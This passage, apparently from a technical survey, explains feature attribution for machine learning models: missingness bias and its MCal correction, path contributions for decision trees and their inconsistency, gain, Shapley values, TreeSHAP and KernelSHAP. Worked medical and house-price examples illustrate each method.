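Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the fill alone and correct the model's outputs instead. They measure missingness bias by comparing the share of inputs that the model assigns to each class before and after masking. Let p(c) be the share of class c before masking and q(c) its share afterwards. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

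bias = Σ q(c) × ln( q(c) / p(c) )

Suppose a model labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". After masking, the model labels 10% "tumour" and 90% "healthy". The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If masking doesn't change these shares, the bias is 0.

This is an imperfect measure of the fill's effect. It would be 0 if masking made the model swap every scan's label, since the shares would still be 50/50. It can also be high when nothing is wrong. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and someone hides every scan completely. The best guess is then "healthy" every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51. Comparing average probabilities instead of predicted classes would avoid the second problem.

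The correction, called MCal, takes the model's raw class scores z for a masked input and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. For example, if black patches tend to lower the score for "tumour", b can raise it again. The training procedure chooses W and b so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the class the model gave the original input. This problem is convex, so ordinary gradient methods find the best solution. The model itself doesn't change. A model with m classes needs m² + m numbers, which is only 20 for four classes but about a million for 1,000 classes, so the correction can overfit when there are many classes. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking, because the bias depends strongly on how much is hidden.

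The tests of MCal used eight medical datasets, with a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions and XGBoost for tables. In the results below, "other fill" means the average colour for images, deleted words for text and average values for tables. "Built-in" means the model's own way of ignoring missing inputs. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | No correction | Other fill | Retraining | Built-in | MCal |
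| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
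| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the other, the brain scans. Changing what fills the removed region made the bias worse on five datasets. Accuracy with MCal was similar or better at all levels of masking.

Surprisingly, letting the transformer ignore hidden patches, a built-in method that Jain and colleagues used with ImageNet, barely helped on the medical images and made the bias slightly worse on the brain scans. One reason may be that hiding a tumour should make the model answer "healthy" more often, which the measure counts as bias. If so, some of MCal's success may come from undoing a reasonable response to lost information.

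On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) ranked highest also sustained the prediction better when the model had the correction. But the corrected and uncorrected models are different functions, so this may only mean that the corrected one is easier to explain.

### Whether it is still the same model

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the new model may rely on different features. Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions about a retrained model might not hold for the original. MCal is less invasive because it leaves the network unchanged, but Sridhar and colleagues write that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier. They expect people to deploy the corrected version, in which case its explanations describe the model people rely on. The objection is more serious if a hospital keeps the original model and uses the corrected one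 only for explanations.

Covert and colleagues require a method's prediction from visible features to equal the model's own prediction when every feature is visible, so F(x) = f(x). MCal can satisfy this condition if the user applies its correction only to masked inputs. The correction is then part of how "hidden" is defined, like the choice between black and blur, and the method still explains the original prediction. Applying a single correction to all inputs, including unmasked ones, can change that prediction and violate the condition. The condition would also permit a retrained model for the masked inputs, but the explanation would then depend on two networks that may work differently.

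A correction that meets the condition can still be bad, and its quality is hard to check. García-Peguinho and colleagues point out that the tests used to judge a correction also hide parts of the input, so they depend on a fill too.

### Unusual inputs as part of a model's behaviour

A reasonable defence of simple fills is that they show how the model actually behaves. If a model classifies a half-blackened image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, an attribution that reflects this is correct about the model. This behaviour can matter in practice, since cameras get dirty and people black out names on documents. On this view, missingness bias is a fault of the model, and correcting it before explaining the model would hide the fault.

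The defence works if the user wants to know what happens when a black square covers part of the image, but not if they want to know which parts of the intact photograph led to the prediction. People usually read a heatmap in the second way. A model can also respond differently to masked inputs than to ordinary ones, in which case these explanations can mislead anyone who relies on them.

Repeating the analysis with a different kind of fill is an easy way to check whether the fill caused a region's high score. Agreement between black and the average colour is weak evidence that the region itself matters, because both fills produce flat patches with sharp edges, and ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes with both. If the region also scores highly with a blur and with patches copied from other photographs, the fill is a much less likely explanation.

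## Crediting features along a decision path

A user who wants to explain a decision tree can avoid choosing a fill by following the input from the root to its leaf and recording how the node average changes:

1. Start with the node average at the root.
2. At each split on the path, take the average of the child node that the input enters and subtract the average of the node it leaves. Credit the difference to the feature that the split tests.
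3. If the path tests a feature more than once, add up its credits.
4. For an ensemble, do this in every tree. Average the results for a random forest and sum them for boosted trees.

The result for each feature is its path contribution. Let t₀, t₁, …, t_L be the nodes on the path, from the root t₀ to the leaf t_L, and let v(t) be the average at node t. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [v(tⱼ) − v(tⱼ₋₁)], summed over the steps j at which node tⱼ₋₁ tests feature i

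Every step belongs to exactly one feature, so the contributions of all the features add up to the sum over all steps. For a path with three steps, this is

[v(t₁) − v(t₀)] + [v(t₂) − v(t₁)] + [v(t₃) − v(t₂)] = v(t₃) − v(t₀)

When the contributions along the path are added up, the intermediate averages cancel, leaving the leaf's value minus the root average. The leaf's value is the prediction, so path contributions always satisfy local accuracy.

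Many papers name the method after Ando Saabas, whose example Loecher (2020) reprints in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*. In the example, a small tree predicts house prices around Boston, in thousands of dollars. It starts from an average of 22.60. For one neighbourhood, the number of rooms lowers this by 2.64, the share of poorer residents by 5.04 and air pollution by 1.96, which gives the prediction of 12.95, apart from rounding. If a tree predicts a class, the contributions explain the probability of that class.

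Computing path contributions takes about as much computation as making one prediction, because the model follows the same path for both. Even the hospital model with 530 trees needs only a few thousand subtractions, whereas LIME and RISE run the whole model thousands of times. Path contributions also have no sampling error. They record exactly how the averages in these particular trees changed for this input.

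A feature's contribution can change from one input to another, unlike a coefficient in a linear model, with which it is easily confused. In the comments on Saabas's post *Interpreting random forests* (2014), a user describes two houses that differed only in living area. The number of rooms contributed −96 to one predicted price and −44 to the other. Saabas explained that changing one feature can send the input down a different branch, where the tree tests other features or uses other thresholds.

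### From chemistry to open-source software

Chemists devised the method to find out which parts of a molecule make it active. *Interpretation of QSAR Models Based on Random Forest Methods* (Kuz'min, Polishchuk and colleagues, 2011) introduced it for random forests that predict an amount. The usual tool at the time, permutation importance, shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers a prediction.

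Polishchuk (2024), in *New methodologies of Machine-Learning modeling of complex chemical systems*, describes a test of the idea on 347 compounds that bind to a serotonin receptor. The features were 7,800 counts of four-atom fragments, and a forest of 750 trees predicted how strongly each compound binds. The chemists divided each fragment's contribution equally among its atoms, so they could add up the contributions of the atoms in any part of a molecule. A chlorine atom at the para position on the molecule's ring lowered the predicted binding by 0.66 on average, which fits earlier findings that groups there obstruct binding.

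The sizes of the contributions correlated at 0.98 with permutation importance. The average contributions of larger molecular parts correlated at 0.88 with those from a linear model trained on the same compounds. The second result is better evidence, because the linear model has no tree structure that could produce the same mistakes. When the team shuffled the binding strengths and trained a new forest, its contributions were unrelated to the originals, as they should be. But these checks compare patterns across many compounds and 750 trees, so they can't show that the credit within a single prediction is fair.

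Palczewska and colleagues extended the method to classification in 2013. Saabas, apparently unaware of the chemists' work, published the same method in October 2014. Most software at the time stored values only in the leaves, so users could not easily compute the contributions. After scikit-learn began storing values for all nodes, Saabas announced a package called *treeinterpreter* in *Random forest interpretation with scikit-learn* (2015). For each case, the package returns the prediction, the contributions, and the root average, labeled "bias".

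By 2017, XGBoost also offered path contributions, according to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and colleagues later called the method an "unpublished heuristic approach", but Kuz'min and colleagues had published it eight years earlier.

### More influence, less credit

The tree from the first section that tests for fever and then cough (Model A) shows a serious problem with path contributions. Lundberg and colleagues compare it with Model B, which tests for cough first and adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. In both models, a quarter of the training cases reach each leaf.

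| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First test | Fever | Cough |
| Output with neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Output with fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Output with cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Output with both | 80 | 90 |
| Averages along the path for a patient with both | 20, 40, 80 | 25, 50, 90 |
| Fever's contribution | 20 | 40 |
| Cough's contribution | 40 | 25 |

Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A. If a patient has a fever, a cough adds 90 points instead of 80, and if not, it adds 10 instead of 0. Yet the credit it gets falls from 40 to 25. Cough also gets less credit than fever within Model B, although a cough has an effect on its own and a fever does not.

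A consistent method rules this out. Let F(S) be the average output of a model when only the features in S are known, and let F′(S) be the same for a changed model. Consistency requires that if

F′(S ∪ {i}) − F′(S) ≥ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) for every set S of other features,

then the attribution of feature i is at least as high for the changed model as for the original. In the example, there are only two sets to check:

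| What is already known | Effect of learning about the cough, Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| The patient has a fever | 40 | 45 |

Both effects are larger in Model B, so cough's attribution must not fall. The path method breaks the rule because it uses only one row of this table, and the order of the tests determines which one. Model A tests for cough second, so cough gets the 40 from the lower row. Model B tests for cough first, so cough gets the 25 from the upper row. (Shapley values avoid this by averaging over both orders.)

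The same problem also makes the comparison of fever with cough within Model B wrong. This matters even to someone who explains only one model and may not care what would happen if the model changed, because people compare features whenever they read an attribution.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed Model A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. Most split the points equally. Some gave more to fever, and even fewer gave more to cough, which is what the path method does. This is only weak evidence against the method, since people's opinions don't determine what a tree does, but it suggests many readers would misunderstand the 20 and the 40.

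### Credit by depth

The effect grows with the number of tests. Suppose a tree returns 80 if four conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and half the cases that reach each test pass it. The averages along the path are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the four tests receive 5, 10, 20 and 40 points. All four conditions are equally necessary, but the last gets eight times as much credit as the first. With ten conditions, it would get 512 times as much.

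This bias makes path contributions most misleading when the combination of conditions is rare. If 90% of cases pass each test, the credits are nearly equal, at 5.8, 6.5, 7.2 and 8.0.

The bias doesn't always favor later tests. Suppose a tree returns 80 if a patient has a fever or a cough, with equal leaves as before, so the root average is 60. If the tree tests for fever first, a patient with both symptoms goes straight to a leaf with the value 80. Fever gets 20 points and cough gets 0, even though cough alone would have produced the same output. A contribution of 0 may only mean that the path ended before the tree tested the feature.

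Ensembles reduce the problem if their trees test features in different orders. If half the trees in a forest compute Model A's function with fever first and the other half with cough first, each symptom's average credit is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30. Lundberg and colleagues note that in an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, path contributions converge to Shapley values. Real trees are not random, since training tends to put informative features near the root. Path contributions still moved closer to Shapley values in the researchers' experiments as the number of trees increased.

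The two methods may be close enough for many purposes. Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared them on 164 public classification datasets and found that their results were very strongly correlated for both random forests and XGBoost. Loecher and Qi also retrained models on random subsets of features and checked how well each method's total scores predicted the resulting error. The two methods did almost equally well, and path contributions took orders of magnitude less computation.

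The correlations for individual cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Loecher and Qi calculated them for one feature at a time across the cases in a dataset. If the path method gave a feature half its Shapley value in every case, the correlation would still be 1, even though the feature would look half as important relative to the others. They found similar results for single trees, where no other trees average out the effect of test order, so this measure may be insensitive to the depth bias. The retraining test is better evidence, but it concerns total scores rather than single predictions.

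Lundberg and Lee did find a difference in a medical example in their 2017 paper. An XGBoost model predicted the cognitive scores of 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study from the activity of groups of genes. They then grouped participants with similar attributions and measured how well the groups explained the cognitive scores. Groups based on the raw gene data did no better than random ones. Groups based on path contributions did significantly better, and groups based on Shapley values did significantly better still.

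### The link to gain

One of the global scores from the first section, commonly called gain, is the total reduction in training error (or in "impurity", when the tree predicts a class) from the splits on a feature. With squared error, Model A's error at the root is 1,200, the average squared distance of the four outputs from 20. The fever split reduces it by 400 and the cough split by the remaining 800. In Model B, cough's gain falls to 625 and fever's rises to 800. Gain is therefore inconsistent in the same way as path contributions.

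Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that the two are directly related. A feature's gain in a tree is the average, over the n training cases, of its path contribution times the true outcome:

gainₖ = (1/n) Σ φₖ(xᵢ) × yᵢ

Model A shows how this works, if the outcomes in the training data match its predictions exactly:

| Training case | Outcome | Fever's contribution | Cough's contribution |
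| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither symptom | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 | −40 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Average of outcome × contribution | | 400 | 800 |

Each feature's contributions average to zero over the training data, so this product is also their covariance with the outcome. A feature has a high gain if its contributions tend to be positive for cases with high outcomes and negative for cases with low ones.

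The formula also shows why gain credits noise. Training picks the splits that best fit the training outcomes, and gain is calculated from those same outcomes. Suppose a split on a meaningless feature happens to separate 100 training patients into two groups of 50, with sickness rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The contributions are +0.2 and −0.2, and the gain is (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.04. Among new patients, the rate would be about 0.5 in both groups, and the same calculation would give about 0.

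Li and colleagues show that this false gain is largest in deep trees with small leaves. Under certain assumptions, the expected total gain for all noise features is at most proportional to d × log(np) / m, where d is the tree's depth, n the number of cases, p the number of features and m the minimum number of cases per leaf. Numerical features and those with many categories are especially prone to false gain because they offer more places to split, and so more chances to fit the data by luck.

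The remedy is to apply the formula to cases the tree has not seen. In a random forest, these are the out-of-bag cases, which each tree's resample leaves out. In tests on simulated and genomic data, the out-of-bag version of gain was often 5 to 10% better than other common scores at ranking relevant features above noise.

### The Titanic passenger ID

Loecher shows that path contributions have the same weakness. He trained a random forest of 100 trees to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID has nothing to do with survival, yet it received a sizeable score when he added up the absolute path contributions over all the passengers. It still did after he shuffled the IDs, so the cause could not be a hidden pattern in the numbering. Permutation importance avoided this problem because it measures accuracy on out-of-bag cases.

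The contributions can still be accurate about the forest, because its trees do split on the ID and a passenger with a different ID could get a different prediction. Seeing the ID in the explanation can help a developer find such faults, but the ID's score doesn't show that the ID helps to predict survival.

The ID still gets a score when only out-of-bag cases are used, because a contribution of +0.2 or −0.2 adds 0.2 to the sum of absolute values whether or not it matches the outcome. Multiplying each out-of-bag attribution by the true outcome before averaging lets the ID's chance matches and mismatches cancel. Loecher demonstrates this with Shapley values, which also gave credit to the ID. Li and colleagues' out-of-bag gain is the same calculation with path contributions.

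In another of Loecher's tests, 5 of 50 features were relevant, and these had fewer distinct values than most of the noise features. He measured how often a relevant feature ranked above a noise feature; random guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary gain scored 0.10, meaning it ranked the noise feature higher about 90% of the time. The best corrected version, which combines training and out-of-bag cases, scored 0.92.

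These corrections produce global scores and need the true outcomes, which are not yet known when a model makes a prediction about a new patient. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) try to extend the idea to single predictions. They start from the fact that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression with one variable for each split, where the terms for all the splits on a feature add up to its path contribution. Their method adds the feature's raw value as another variable, includes the out-of-bag cases, and penalises large coefficients to shrink the effect of splits that looked useful by chance.

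Across 12 datasets, models that used only the features this method selected predicted about 10% better on average than models that used features selected by other methods. The comparison included LIME, Shapley values and a method that credits each feature with the reduction in impurity along the path, but it did not include ordinary path contributions. The new scores add up to the output of the new regression, not the forest's. They may well be better for finding features that predict the outcome, but they explain the forest's prediction less directly.

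Impurity scores along the path are still used because they take little computation, for example in *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025). These scores measure how well the tests on a feature separate the classes, not whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

### Regularised boosted trees

Boosted trees raise a further question, which is what the value of an inner node should be. XGBoost by default shrinks the value of each leaf towards zero to reduce overfitting. For squared error, the value is

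leaf value = α × (sum of the errors left by earlier trees) / (number of cases + λ)

where α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is 1 by default. Without the penalty, the average output over the cases in a node equals the value that the node would have if it were a leaf. With the penalty, the two differ, and a path method has to choose one.

In *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, Sun (2022) argues for giving each inner node the value it would have as a leaf. The resulting method, PreDecomp, uses these values along the decision path, while XGBoost's own path contributions use average outputs.

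Sun's example has three training cases with outcomes of 0, 1 and −1. One feature separates the third case from the others, and another separates the second. The two splits are equally good, so chance determines which one the tree uses. With λ = 1 and α = 1, a split on the first feature gives the first two cases a value of (0 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3 and the third a value of −1 / (1 + 1) = −1/2.

| | Split on first feature | Split on second feature |
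| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value, average output | 1/18 | −1/18 |
| Starting value, PreDecomp | 0 | 0 |

With average outputs, the sign of the starting value depends on an arbitrary choice. With PreDecomp, the starting value is 0 either way, because the root's value as a leaf doesn't depend on the splits below it. Both versions are locally accurate. If the tree splits on the first feature, that feature's contribution for the third case is −1/2 with PreDecomp and −5/9 with average outputs. Adding the starting value gives −1/2 with either version.

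The difference is large here because there are only three cases. A penalty of 1 halves the value of a leaf with one case but lowers that of a leaf with 100 cases by only about 1%, so the choice makes little difference for models with large leaves.

PreDecomp also keeps the link to gain. Multiplying a feature's contributions in each tree by the errors that tree was meant to correct, then summing over the training data, gives the feature's total gain, apart from the factor α. Sun applies the same formula to held-out data to get a global score called TreeInner. In simulations with 5 relevant features among 50 or 80, TreeInner was the best at distinguishing them from noise in three of four tasks, and results for the fourth varied too much to show which method was best.

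Sun also proves that PreDecomp recovers each feature's own effect if the features are independent, the true outcome is a sum of separate effects, and data and trees are unlimited. The proof does not apply to the fever and cough trees, where the effect of one symptom depends on the other. PreDecomp still follows a single order of tests in each tree, so it does not remove the depth bias.

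## Averaging over the order of features in a tree

Path contributions measure the effects of an input's features in a single order, the one in which the tree tests them. Model A tests for fever first, which gives fever 20 points and cough 40. Testing for cough first would swap these numbers without changing any prediction. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all possible orders, so each symptom gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points.

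Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a prediction, the players are the features. Let F(S) be the model's average output when only the features in S are visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. For example, three features have six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them and last in two, and it comes second in the other two, once after each of the others. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

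For the patient with both symptoms, the two trees from the previous section have these averages:

| Visible features | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

In Model B, fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 30. Cough adds 25 or 45, so it gets 35. These sum to the full difference of 65. Cough gets more credit in Model B than in Model A, and more than fever within Model B, whereas path contributions got both comparisons backwards.

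Averaging also removes the depth bias. In the tree with four equally necessary conditions, the path contributions were 5, 10, 20 and 40, but the Shapley values are all 18.75. In the tree where either symptom is enough, fever and cough get 10 points each instead of 20 and 0.

Lundberg and colleagues use the same averaging to prove that path contributions converge to Shapley values in an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees. Each node in such a tree picks its feature at random from those not yet tested, and every path tests all of them. Each path therefore tests the features in a random order, and averaging over enough trees covers all orders equally. Trained trees don't pick features at random, and many of their paths end early, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two methods agree for any particular trained ensemble. It does make it less surprising that they often agree for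 large ones.

### The properties behind the formula

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values from three properties. These are local accuracy and consistency, both discussed earlier, and missingness, which means that a feature already absent from the input gets an attribution of 0. Their theorem is that, for a given way of hiding features, only the Shapley value has all three properties. They call the resulting attributions SHAP values.

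The theorem needs one more condition, because a method can satisfy all three properties without averaging over any orders. For example, a method that always reveals fever before cough gives fever 20 and cough 40 in Model A, and fever 20 and cough 45 in Model B. These attributions add up correctly, and cough's attribution rises when the model depends on it more. Path contributions are inconsistent because their order changes with the tree, and a fixed order avoids that.

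The missing condition is symmetry, which requires two features with the same effect in every situation to get the same attribution. It rules out the fixed order, because fever and cough are interchangeable in Model A. The example shows that symmetry is needed, although Lundberg and Lee consider it redundant. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) includes symmetry in the standard list of properties that define the Shapley value.

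Someone who doesn't need the attributions to add up can instead use the Banzhaf value from the section on random masks, which weights all sets of other features equally. Suppose a tree returns 80 when three independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and half the cases meet each condition. The average prediction is 10 when no conditions are known to hold, 20 when one is, 40 when two are and 80 when all three are. Each condition has a Shapley value of 23.3 and a Banzhaf value of 22.5. The Shapley values total 70, the difference between the prediction and the overall average, while the Banzhaf values total 67.5. Both methods treat the conditions equally, so the case for Shapley values depends largely on how much a reader wants the attributions to add up to that difference.

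The properties also don't specify how to hide a feature. The table gives the results for Model A under two definitions of "hidden". The last column is the drop in output when both symptoms are hidden.

| Method | Fever | Cough | Sum | Drop to divide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path contributions | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Occlusion, averaging both branches | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Shapley value, averaging both branches | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
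| Occlusion, setting the symptom to "no" | 80 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Shapley value, setting the symptom to "no" | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

Averaging over orders removes occlusion's double counting, but each symptom still gets either 30 or 40 points, depending on the definition of "hidden". A doctor who wants to know how far the output would fall if this patient had no cough should use the occlusion score of 80, because neither Shapley value measures that drop.

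### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every subset

Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes F(S) from the tree itself. It follows the input's branch at splits on visible features and averages both branches, weighted by cover, at splits on hidden ones. In Model B with only the fever visible, the root splits on cough, which is hidden, and its two branches have equal weight. With a fever, the output is 0 on the branch without a cough and 90 on the branch with a cough, so F = 45.

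Doing this separately for every set of visible features takes time proportional to TL2ⁿ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree and n is the number of features. With 100 features, 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to handle all the sets in one pass through the tree.

Their algorithm works leaf by leaf. Each leaf's contribution to F(S) is its value multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path. The factor for a visible feature is 1 if the input passes all the path's tests on it and 0 otherwise. The factor for a hidden feature is the share of training cases that those tests let through. In Model A, the leaf with the value 80 has a factor of 1 for each visible symptom and 0.5 for each hidden one. It contributes 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 when neither symptom is visible, 40 when one is, and 80 when both are.

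A path with ten features still has 1,024 subsets. But the weight of a subset in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm can add up the products for all subsets of the same size and store 11 totals instead. A step called EXTEND updates the totals whenever the path tests a new feature. The new feature either stays hidden, which leaves a subset's size unchanged, or becomes visible, which increases it by one:

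new total(k) = hidden factor × old total(k) + visible factor × old total(k − 1)

For the leaf with the value 80, the totals develop like this:

| | No features visible | One visible | Two visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the root | 1 | | |
| After the fever test | 0.5 | 1 | |
| After the cough test | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

At the leaf, the algorithm needs the effect of each feature given the others. A second step, UNWIND, reverses EXTEND for one feature and so recovers the totals for subsets of the rest. Unwinding fever leaves 0.5 and 1, the totals for cough alone. With two features, each position in the order has a weight of ½, and making fever visible changes its factor from 0.5 to 1:

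fever = 80 × (1 − 0.5) × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1) = 30

The other leaves in Model A have a value of 0, so this is the whole attribution. (The published algorithm builds the order weights into the totals as it descends, but the result is the same.) When a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm also uses UNWIND to remove the feature's old factors, then combines them with those of the new test and extends again.

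Features that aren't on the path to a leaf can be left out of that leaf's calculation, because adding a player who contributes nothing to a game doesn't change the other players' Shapley values. A leaf that depends on three features therefore needs the same work whether the model has ten features or ten thousand.

Let D be the greatest number of tests between the root and a leaf. Each leaf requires up to D unwindings of up to D steps each, so the running time grows at most in proportion to T × L × D², written O(TLD²). For trees of depth 10, D² is only 100, and explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 such trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

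### KernelSHAP for any model

A neural network has no branches to average, so computing its Shapley values requires a fill and many runs of the model. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, does this with the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME. It drops LIME's limit on the number of coefficients and weights a mask with k visible features by

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

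where C(n, k) is the number of masks with k visible features. With ten features, a mask that shows one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that shows five has a weight of 0.0014, 70 times less. LIME also favours masks close to the original image, but KernelSHAP gives just as much weight to those that hide nearly everything. The formula gives an infinite weight to the masks that show everything or nothing. In practice, this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on both, which guarantees local accuracy.

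If the regression uses all 2ⁿ masks, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's intuition is that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and an average is the number that minimises squared error, so some choice of weights should make a regression return Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weights give other recognisable solutions, such as the Banzhaf value when the weights are equal.

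In the three-region example from the section on random masks, where the output is 1 only if regions 1 and 2 are both visible, KernelSHAP gives these regions 0.5 each, as the unweighted fit did. But its constant is 0 instead of −0.25, so its prediction is exactly right for the full image and the fully hidden one. Its prediction is wrong by 0.5 whenever only one of regions 1 and 2 is visible.

With more than a few dozen features, KernelSHAP has to use a random sample of masks, so it has sampling error, as LIME does. Sarpong and Commey note that the sampled version is also biased. TreeSHAP has no sampling error because it accounts for every subset.

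Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, measured the error on eight datasets. To compare against the true Shapley values, they used neural networks with fewer than 30 features, for which they could try every mask, and random forests for the larger datasets. Each method had 40 model runs per feature. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true attributions, divided by the squared size of the true ones.

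| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Permutation SHAP (samples random orders) | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Leverage SHAP (KernelSHAP with better-chosen masks) | 0.00046 |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 |

The square root of KernelSHAP's figure is about 0.03, so its typical error was around 3% of the overall size of the attributions. That is small enough for most purposes, though it could still reverse the ranking of two features with similar scores. KernelSHAP was more accurate than Permutation SHAP on average, but its error was about twice as large on the breast cancer data.

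Witter and colleagues propose Tree MSR, which trains a boosted ensemble on the masks and the model's outputs. It computes the ensemble's Shapley values exactly, then uses the sampled masks to correct for the difference between the ensemble and the model. Tree MSR had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets, though the comparison favors it on the larger ones, where the model being explained was also made of trees. KernelSHAP did better with few samples, because the ensemble then had too little data to learn from.

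### User studies and the benchmark

The evidence that people prefer Shapley values comes mainly from the researchers who developed TreeSHAP. In the study from the previous section, the 34 people who divided Model A's 60 points came from Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. They weren't chosen for their knowledge of machine learning, and they could enter any numbers they liked.

A larger study by Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to explain a "sickness score" for three patients under each of four simple rules, making 12 scenarios. The score depended on whether both symptoms were present, whether at least one was, whether exactly one was, or on a sum of separate effects. Methods based on Shapley values matched the participants' consensus in all 12 scenarios. Path contributions differed from the consensus in several scenarios where the effects were not additive, and they changed with the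 order of the tests in the tree.

These results suggest that Shapley values are easier for people to interpret correctly, which is useful in itself. But the trees had only two relevant features, and an equal split is an obvious choice when two symptoms play the same role. A similar study would probably be hard to run on a model with hundreds of trees, because participants couldn't work out the right answer for themselves.

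The same researchers also compared TreeSHAP with other methods, including KernelSHAP, LIME and path contributions, on 21 metrics. Three of these are running time, local accuracy and consistency. The other 18 measure the effect on the model of keeping or removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. They cover positive, negative and absolute attributions, with three ways of replacing the missing values: averages, random values from other cases, and values estimated from the remaining features.

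TreeSHAP did best overall, but Lundberg and colleagues designed both the method and the metrics, and any exact method for Shapley values scores perfectly on local accuracy and consistency by definition. The 18 tests of the model's behaviour are more informative, although they are variations on one idea and all depend on a fill. The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), calls the explanations "optimal", which is true only in the sense that they satisfy the chosen properties.

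### Faster algorithms in 2026

The newest algorithms replace the totals for each subset size with an integral. Imagine that every feature becomes visible at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, and a feature that appears at time p finds each of the others already visible with probability p. Its Shapley value is therefore its average effect at time p, averaged over all values of p. For the leaf with the value 80 in Model A, this gives

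fever = 80 × (1 − 0.5) × ∫₀¹ [ (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 1 ] dp = 40 × 0.75 = 30

The bracket is the expected factor for cough. Each additional feature on the path would multiply it by another bracket of the same form, so the expression under the integral is always a polynomial in p.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, computes such integrals as a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at a few fixed points. With m points, it is exact for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1. One point is enough for the fever tree, since the bracket equals 0.75 at p = 0.5. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, the method of Wettenstein and colleagues, always uses eight points. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different features, and in their tests the error on longer paths was too small to matter at the precision of the output.

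The work at each node no longer grows with the depth of the tree. On 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. The gains were smallest for models with shallow trees, which were already fast to explain. Explaining 1,000 predictions of a model with 10,000 trees took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. On a GPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the existing GPU version.

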